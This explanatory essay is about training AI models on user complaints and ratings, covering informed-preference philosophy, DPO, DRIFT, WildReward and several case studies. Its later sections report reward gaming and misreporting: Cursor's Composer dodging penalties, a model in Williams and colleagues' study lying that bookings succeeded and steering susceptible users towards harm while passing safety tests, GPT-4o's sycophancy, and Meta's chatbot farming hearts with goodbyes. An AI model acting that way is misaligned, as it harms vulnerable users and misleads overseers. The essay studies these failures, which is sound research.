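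Both examples involve one missing fact, but requiring full information creates further problems. The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could appreciate all the lives open to her well enough to compare them. For example, part of what it is like to grow up Amish may be not knowing much about the alternatives, so a judge who already knows them can't have that experience. She could live each life in turn, forgetting the previous ones, and get all the memories back at the end, but it isn't clear that she could hold them all in mind and still judge sensibly. She might also look back on her ordinary life with horror, much as people imagine life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead, which few people would accept as advice.

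Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. A tactless woman's informed adviser has to feel empathy to understand how the woman's remarks hurt her friends, so gaining that information changes who is judging. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. An adviser able to appreciate both a sensitive life and an obtuse one might need to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

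Norlin replies that these arguments count only against full information, and leave open the view that a person's good is what she would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's objections, that people's ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with what currently motivates them. He proposes counting those ideals among their motivations.

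It is also unclear why information should matter if what is good for someone depends on what she wants. The philosopher David Enoch compares this to cleaning a watch, which makes sense because the time is a fact that the watch is supposed to track. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to clean it. Similarly, if her desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives her a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone testing which ice cream he likes best might clean his palate between flavours so that he can taste each one properly, even if there is no correct flavour to prefer.

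Egonsson (2006) asks what the point is of satisfying a preference that nobody actually has. For Ron the answer is easy, because he will recover and be glad. It is much harder when someone would form the preference only after a transformation she will never go through. A developer should therefore stay close to Ron's case, for example by telling a user a particular fact she lacked, such as that the invoice was never sent, and asking whether her opinion has changed. The further he goes beyond facts she could learn and react to herself, the more he is guessing what a different person would want.

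### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a more basic criticism, which also applies to informed preferences. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and conflict between situations. Even with all the facts, there may be no settled answer to what someone would prefer. Preferences can also be ethically unacceptable. The paper therefore proposes aligning AI systems with the standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and says everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate those standards.

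Suppose a student asks an AI tutor to write her essay. She knows she will get a good mark but learn nothing, and after careful thought she still wants the tutor to write it. A tutor designed to satisfy informed preferences would seem to have a reason to do so, while one that followed the standards of its role would help her write it herself.

A defender of complaints can accept much of this. A complaint can report a broken standard rather than state a preference. A user who says "It told me the invoice had gone out" is accusing the assistant of breaking a standard that almost anyone would want an assistant to keep, and the accusation would be worth investigating even if the user didn't mind much. Complaints are also needed to set the standards, since people can hardly negotiate what a tutor should do without hearing from anyone who has had one.

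The two views still differ on how to treat the student's complaint that the tutor won't write her essay. If the tutor should satisfy preferences, her complaint counts against it, but if it should meet standards, it may have done its job, and her complaint is at most a reason to reconsider the standard. The second view seems to better describe how people treat good teachers. But it doesn't solve the problem of partial observation, because users can't report violations they never saw.

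### How far information moves opinions

Nobody can interview a fully informed person, but political scientists have measured how ordinary people's views change when they learn more. The best-known method is the deliberative poll, developed by James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts from different sides, and then answer the same survey again.

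The changes can be large. About 300 people met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime at the first national deliberative poll. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend in Texas discussing national politics. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%.

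A deliberative poll gives participants information, but also a polite setting, a moderator and the company of people who disagree, so it is hard to say how much of the change in their opinions comes from facts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also shown that discussion can make opinions more extreme, as when groups of like-minded people in Colorado talked about climate change and same-sex couples. Fishkin replies that his groups are mixed and have moderators and balanced briefings. That is a fair reply, but the results then depend on who decides what is balanced.

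In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus used statistics instead of meetings to estimate how Americans would answer survey questions if they knew as much about politics as the best-informed respondents but kept the same age, income, party and so on. Overall opinion on a typical question moved by roughly seven percentage points. His method assumes that people who know more differ from otherwise similar people only in what they know, but they may also be more interested in politics or have had different upbringings. In *Rethinking the Role of Political Information* (2011), Matthew Levendusky found much smaller effects after allowing for more of these differences.

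Martin Gilens avoided that problem in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) by giving randomly selected people one relevant fact. Some learned that crime had been falling, which reduced their support for spending on prisons. Others learned that foreign aid made up less than 1% of the federal budget, which reduced their support for cutting aid. The effects were largest among people who already knew the most about politics, because their general knowledge had not made up for lacking the particular fact.

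Facts don't always change opinions, however. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told Americans how many immigrants there were. People corrected their estimates but hardly changed their views on immigration, perhaps because those views had never depended on the number.

A developer who learns that a user was missing a fact can't assume she would change her mind if she knew it, so he has to tell her and ask whether she has.

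### Weighing a report by what the person could observe

A report should count in proportion to how well the person could observe what she is reporting. This follows from the arithmetic used earlier for the woman with the video feed. Suppose a clerk who can see the client's inbox complains 80% of the time when the assistant fails to send an invoice and 2% of the time when it succeeds. Her complaint then multiplies the odds of failure by 40. A professor of computer science who has seen only the assistant's favourable summary is equally likely to complain either way, so neither his complaint nor his silence should change anyone's estimate.

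Expertise matters when observing something takes skill. A patient may not be able to spot a tumour on an X-ray, for example. But the relevant skill is specific, as Gilens found with political facts, and someone who has it still needs access to the X-ray. The table applies the rule to some common subjects of complaint.

| Subject of the report | Who is well placed to judge |
|---|---|
| The answer was confusing or condescending | The user who read it |
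| The product didn't meet her needs | The user, after trying it |
| The medical advice was wrong | A clinician who can see the advice and the patient's details |
| The assistant skipped a step and concealed it | Anyone who can read and understand the full record |
| A month of use made her less happy | Researchers with a comparison group, using her own reports of how she feels |
| A particular component caused the failure | An engineer who can change that component and run the task again |

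People often know their own experience best but are poor judges of its hidden causes, and learning the outcome doesn't necessarily help them identify those causes. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people command a fleet in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and received their score at the end. After a bad result, they often failed to identify the decisions responsible and changed how they used the wrong adviser. The analysis included only 26 players, and they had 30 seconds for each decision, so users under less pressure might do better. But these players had seen both advisers' recommendations, their own decisions and the score, which is more than most people know when they complain about an AI system.

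The company comparing A and B can therefore rely on B's users to say whether B is pleasant to work with. But it shouldn't take their lack of complaints about invoices as evidence that B sent the invoices, unless the users had some way of finding out.

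## Training a language model on user dissatisfaction

Developers can also train the model itself on users' complaints to improve its answers to later users. Many training methods need examples of good answers, but users rarely point these out. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, the collection of everyday conversations with GPT models. It labelled 17% negative and 1% positive. The other 82% were neutral, mostly because the user had moved on to an unrelated request.

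The simplest way to train on a log of user conversations is to imitate the logged answers, but this can make a model much worse. When Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 37.9% to 18.9% (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026). AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare each answer with one from a reference model. Some of the logged answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A log like this is more useful for teaching a model what to avoid than for giving it answers to imitate.

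### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Standard RLHF first fits a reward model to such pairs, but DPO adjusts the language model directly. The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

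- x is the request, with any conversation before it.
- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen reference copy. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
- β sets how strongly the gap between the two log-ratios counts. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the frozen copy is enough to make the loss low.
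- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about seven times as likely as the frozen copy to give the preferred answer, and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

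The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give 0.47, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. DPO also relies completely on the labels, so if someone swapped them, it would train the model towards the worse answer.

### Pairing a disliked answer with a new one

A chat log provides plenty of rejected answers but few preferred ones to pair with them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, have the model being trained write the preferred answers itself:

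1. Start with conversations in which GPT-4 has labelled the user dissatisfied, and keep the answers those users disliked.
2. Train the model briefly on 491 pairs from the log in which a user disliked one answer and was satisfied with a revised one.
3. Have the current model write a new answer to each of the other requests. Its prompt includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve.
4. Use DPO to train the model to prefer the new answer to the disliked one.
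5. Repeat from step 3 with the updated model.

They tested this on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using about 11,000 disliked answers. They compared it with two other methods, SPIN and iterative DPO. SPIN treats answers that satisfied users as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected, but the log contained only about 4,000 satisfying answers. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers, and the one it wrote after seeing the user's complaint is treated as preferred.

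The table gives results after two rounds. WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users. The adjusted AlpacaEval win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| | WildBench, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Adjusted, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, 14B | Adjusted, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 55.1 | 36.7 | 43.6 |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 45.8 |
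| SPIN | 37.9 | 20.6 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 46.2 | 35.8 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 32.9 | 37.9 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 58.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

DRIFT raised both models' WildBench scores by about three points, while the other two methods lowered them. Its AlpacaEval gains of about nine points shrank to 3.0 and 1.4 after adjusting for response length. Training on the 491 pairs alone produced most of the smaller model's adjusted gain, and the larger model scored slightly lower after two rounds of DRIFT than after training on those pairs. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 3 12B, its WildBench score rose by one point after the first round and fell almost to its starting level after the second.

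Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why SPIN did so badly. As a model learns to write answers like the ones that satisfied users, SPIN's preferred and rejected answers become interchangeable, and the updates cancel out. DRIFT's rejected answers don't change as the model improves, so the two answers in each pair stay different. Wang and colleagues also prove that a small DRIFT update improves the model on average, but the proof assumes that some of the new answers are better and that learning from the pairs containing them helps, and it leaves out the harm that the remaining pairs could do.

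### How much of the gain comes from complaints

DRIFT does not check whether a new answer is better than the one the user disliked. If a user objects to a wrong date and the model repeats the date in more polished prose, DPO still trains the model to favour the new version. The method works only if the new answers are better often enough to outweigh such cases.

The content of users' complaints also made little difference. In one test with the 7B model, Wang and colleagues removed the complaint and the instruction to improve from the prompt. The model then scored 51.0 on WildBench after two rounds, compared with 51.7 when both were included. The complaints therefore seem to have mattered mainly for choosing which answers to reject.

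DRIFT's gains may not have required real users. Wang and colleagues also ran it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had complained. The 7B model gained less on WildBench than it had with real dissatisfaction, but the 14B model gained more. In the experiment with real users, all the rejected answers came from GPT models and all the new ones from Qwen, so Qwen may have partly learned to write less like an older GPT model. Using GPT answers that nobody had complained about as the rejected ones would be a good test of this, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

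The labels are another weakness, because GPT-4 was used to label users as dissatisfied, and software does this unreliably. One detector that Saito and colleagues tested improved from 20%, barely better than guessing, to 33% when it could compare a user's message with her previous one. Short messages like "SHORTER" are easier to recognise as complaints alongside the user's previous message.

Both benchmarks measure how helpful an answer seems to a judge. Wang and colleagues found little change in how often attempts to bypass the model's safety training succeeded, or in how toxic its answers were. That is reassuring, but none of these tests measure whether the model became more honest or whether people were better off for using it.

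### Turning reactions into scores

DRIFT doesn't check the new answers, but a reward model could. Peng and colleagues trained one, WildReward, on how users reacted to answers in WildChat. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sorted the reactions into five categories, four of which became scores.

| Reaction | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
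| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

This left about 186,000 examples. Some of their labels are guesses about what users thought. Peng and colleagues counted 12,310 unclear messages as positive because the same user had sent a positive message on a similar topic within two turns. This assumption held in 90% of the 20 such cases they had checked. When a message was unclear, the labelling prompt also allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the quality of the answer and record a good one as positive engagement or a poor one as rejection. WildReward therefore learned partly from a model's ratings of the answers, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were produced this way.

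The scores have an order, but the distances between them mean little. An outright rejection is worse than a correction, but nobody knows by how much. WildReward therefore estimates three probabilities for each answer: that the user's reaction y will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Training minimises

L = −Σ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k)) ]

where k runs from 1 to 3, and 1(y > k) is 1 if the real reaction was above level k and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose the model's three probabilities for an answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the user responded with positive engagement, the loss is 0.84. It is 1.24 if she corrected an error and 3.44 if she rejected the answer outright, so the loss grows as the real reaction gets further below what the model expected.

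The score for the answer is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7

This is the average level the model expects. It does treat the levels as equally spaced, although the training loss doesn't.

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with reward models trained on pairs of answers. The larger version of WildReward, with 8 billion parameters, was the best at choosing a correct answer over a more polished wrong one, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best model. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, while the best model scored 95.1%. Peng and colleagues also found that, with the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

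They then used WildReward to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. During training, Llama generated eight answers to each request, WildReward scored them, and DPO trained Llama to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When all the answers were generated before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. Unlike a fixed log of complaints, a reward model can keep scoring new answers as the language model changes.

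### Complaints about justified refusals

Some users complain because a chatbot rightly refused to help them. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for these cases by checking whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful. It found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and the researchers corrected the labels.

To test whether the corrections mattered, WildReward retrained its smaller model without them. The test used harmful requests, where the model should prefer a refusal, and harmless ones, where it should prefer a helpful answer.

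| | With the corrections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: prefers the refusal | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless requests: prefers the helpful answer | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour compliance with harmful requests. A language model trained on its scores could learn to comply with such requests. The reward model's accuracy on general chat, mathematics and programming changed by a point or less, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed the problem.

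Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals are rare in chat logs, which is probably why so few labels had such a large effect. If most reactions to refusals are angry, a few hundred labels can determine how a reward model scores refusals in general.

The 572 complaints may all have been sincere. Someone who asks for a phishing email and gets a refusal is dissatisfied, and he is right that the chatbot didn't do what he asked. But his complaint is about how the answer served him, and the people he meant to defraud aren't in the conversation. His dissatisfaction doesn't show that the answer was bad, and a developer who scores the answer by his reaction assumes that nobody else's interests count.

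The corrections also made the reward model prefer a refusal for 28% of harmless requests, compared with 3% without them. People have good reason to complain about such refusals. Peng and colleagues' check was meant to leave those complaints alone, but it depended on a list of harmful subjects that included violence, self-harm and sexual content. That list is a normative assumption that users' reactions could not have supplied, and developers with a different list would get a different reward model.

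### Learning from what the complaint says

DRIFT and WildReward turn a complaint into a label for the whole answer, which loses most of what the user said. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the wording of the complaint to work out which parts of the answer to change.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she said YES or NO only. The method takes the answer the model already gave and calculates how likely each word would have been if the model had seen the objection in advance. For the word (or piece of a word) yᵢ, the training signal is

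Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where o is the user's next message and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that point. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.84 and lowers the probability of continuing with a comma from 0.60 to 0.03 (these numbers are invented). The signals are then +0.18 and −3.0. Training makes the model slightly more likely to say "YES" and much less likely to go on, even when no objection is in view. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to do without some information what it already does with it.

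The method needs no separate labels for satisfaction. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic problem, it hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the dataset that DRIFT used. Qwen3-8B's adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming questions.

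The method can also adapt a model to one person. In one test, a simulated user liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the change. Real people are less consistent, and they don't comment on style after every answer.

More detailed criticism may make this kind of training work better. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model using criticism of each step in its reasoning. This model scored 16 points higher than one that learned only whether its answers were right, and five points higher than one that learned from correct solutions. However, the criticism came from another model, and few users would go through a chatbot's reasoning line by line.

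Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under idealised conditions their training signal measures how much the user values the answer. One condition is that people choose their next message according to the same exponential formula that Jeon, Milli and Dragan applied to words and actions. The method therefore needs a normative assumption too. Even if the assumption holds, the model learns what the user wants, which might be help with a phishing email. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to make the model unsafe. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, but didn't test this.

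### Choosing a different update for each part of a complaint

A developer also has to decide which future answers a complaint should affect, since many complaints apply only to the person who made them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a model split each message into separate points and sort them by comparing them with the original request:

- A "Fix" is something every fully valid answer to the request must do, such as getting a fact right. It changes how the model answers by default.
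- A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as explaining an idea with an analogy about kitchens. The model learns to apply it only where it seems to suit the request.
- A "Null" is unrelated, too vague or in conflict with the request, and the model learns nothing from it.

Two small add-ons to the language model handle the first two groups. The first add-on learns the fixes with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The second reads the request and the draft answer, and either leaves the draft unchanged or suggests a change.

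Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the points in real users' messages as fixes, with 43% classified as optional refinements and 38% as neither. Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that its meeting summary has the wrong date and that she would like the decisions first. The four methods would use her message roughly as follows.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| DRIFT | The whole summary is worse than a new one |
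| WildReward | A summary like this one deserves a score of 2 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The date and the opening should have been less likely |
| Li and colleagues | The date must be right, and putting decisions first may suit some summaries |

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 of WildReward's examples. The model's score for following precise instructions rose from 82.6% to 86.4%, and its adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. When they also trained the model to apply optional refinements by default, along with the fixes, the scores were 82.9% and 44.6%, so nearly all the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that developers shouldn't turn every request into a general rule.

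In the same experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method made Qwen3-8B worse than before training, with scores of 79.8% and 41.8%. This contradicts the gains they reported for the same model. Li and colleagues used different conversations and trained only a small add-on, which may explain the difference. Each team found that its own method worked, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either result.

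Real complaints are hard to learn from, perhaps because many contain too little usable information. In a separate check, a language model judged whether each user's first piece of feedback was relevant, helped diagnose the problem, was specific and could be acted on. Only 50% of real feedback met all four conditions, compared with 97% of feedback from a simulated user. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore do much worse with real ones.

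Sorting complaints this way helps a developer decide how widely to apply them, but it doesn't solve the problem of justified refusals. Li and colleagues' rules take the original request as the standard. If someone asks for a phishing email and then complains that the chatbot didn't write one, the complaint counts as a fix, because any answer that fully met the request would include the email. Under these rules, the model should learn from that complaint by default. A developer would need to check whether the request was acceptable before sorting the complaint.

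## Checking that complaints fall because problems were fixed

Once a developer trains a model to draw fewer complaints, the number of complaints is no longer an independent measure of how well the model works. Complaints fall when problems are fixed, but they also fall when the model flatters users, hides its failures from them, or behaves badly only with people who rarely complain.

Cursor retrains its coding assistant, Composer, every few hours on programmers' reactions. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and programmers kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often. The second figure makes it more likely that complaints fell because the edits improved, since programmers have little reason to keep bad code.

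However, Cursor found that Composer had also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, for instance to read a file, so Composer could avoid a bad score by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer a question, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

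### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

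OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

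OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

People soon began sharing examples. In the favourite of Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, a Reddit user said ChatGPT had called his plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and told him to invest $30,000 in it. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had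 focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up.

So users' complaints helped expose a fault that their ratings had probably helped cause. The difference may come from who was judging and when. A man who has just read that his business plan is brilliant has a reason to press thumbs-up that a stranger reading the same answer on Reddit doesn't. Someone who has used the chatbot all weekend may also notice that it calls everything brilliant. OpenAI didn't compare the two kinds of feedback directly, so this is only a likely explanation.

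The episode is weaker evidence about ratings than people sometimes assume. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its account an early assessment. It also listed user feedback as only one of the signals it was watching that weekend and didn't say how much the public complaints mattered. The product had 500 million weekly users and the fault was unusually easy to spot, and users might not have caught a subtler one.

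OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over such behaviour even when user trials look good. It later wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

### Models that learned which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this kind of training could go. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations came from four settings:

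- A user talks to a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see the error.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that gives away his own opinion.

The researchers designed the simulated users so that bad behaviour could earn good ratings. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Either response could reduce complaints without getting the user a ticket.

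Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users susceptible, and described those users to the model as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice, and it did so even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible. A company that tracked complaints wouldn't notice the problem, because the people who would have complained were getting good answers.

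Williams and colleagues tried several safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety training into each round. This didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.
- They ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original. With 2% of users susceptible, the difference disappeared.

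The extra safety data improved the scores on these tests without removing the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was solved. Checking conversations with a language model worked better when the harm was obvious, but could miss subtler steering. The check also had to use conversations like those in training, because other prompts might not trigger the behaviour.

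The researchers repeated the main result with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, they never tested the models on real users, and they admit that the setting with harmful first-time decisions was unrealistic. The study shows that training on ratings can produce a model that singles out susceptible people, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

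### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with real users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark a reply with a heart and do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction no weight in the first, a small weight in the second and a larger weight in the third. They also trained all three with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million user messages.

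| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% | – |
| Small | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Larger | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot had become more cheerful and started saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the larger weight sometimes signed off repeatedly, even when the user had typed gibberish or just "ok". Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

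Before this training, Meta had good reasons to trust hearts. People who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. After training, hearts went up as the reward model predicted, but the extra hearts no longer meant that the chatbot was more useful. The 28% increase was only about 280 more hearts per million messages, while the chatbot's lower helpfulness could affect people who never gave a heart.

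The same thing could happen with complaints. A user who has accepted a friendly goodbye won't be there to complain about the next answer.

Another team at Meta stopped using predicted ratings as a direct training target. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up, a heart and whether the user would carry on talking, and found four problems with them:

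- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictors favoured long answers over useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of good to bad ratings from others, such as making images. A predictor can do well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.
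- The predictors paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had already seemed before the latest reply.

In Cursor's case the reward had produced too many clarifying questions, and here it would have produced too few. The team kept two of the predictors, but only to help choose training examples.

The team compared version 12 with its predecessor using two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and the other on conversations with internal testers. The first scored version 12 higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but the second did so only 43.7% of the time. When the public tried version 12, engagement was 2.9% lower than with the version it was meant to replace. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a sign that training has gone too far, and try to keep both figures below 65%. This check is useful for protecting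 how much people use the product, which the team was trying to increase, but it would not detect whether the characters kept people talking longer than was good for them.

### High ratings before regret

Meta's studies don't measure whether the people who gave good ratings were worse off. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring this. It used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and found that about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of leaving the person with false beliefs, one in 2,100 of leaving them with value judgements that weren't really theirs, and one in 6,000 of leading them to act against their own values. In one common pattern, people asked Claude what to say to a partner or relative and sent the reply word for word.

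The researchers then looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. But they gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had actually adopted a judgement or taken an action that wasn't their own. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly".

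People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were an exception. They kept giving above-average ratings, even though some had acted on those beliefs, for example by ending relationships. People don't regret a mistake they haven't noticed, so their regret can't be used to correct it.

The software often recognised that people had acted against their values because they expressed regret, so their lower ratings aren't surprising. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The study is still good evidence that a thumbs-up can come before regret, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

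A standard reward model didn't reduce disempowering answers much either. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They collected 32 answers to each and picked among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of disempowering answers was about the same as when picking at random.

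### People who value what others call flattery

Some people like agreeable chatbots and don't regret it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They estimated, by matching lists of words, that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.46% was negative. Word matching is crude and people who post about the subject are unlikely to be typical, so these figures are weak evidence of how common each view is among users, though the posts do show that both views exist.

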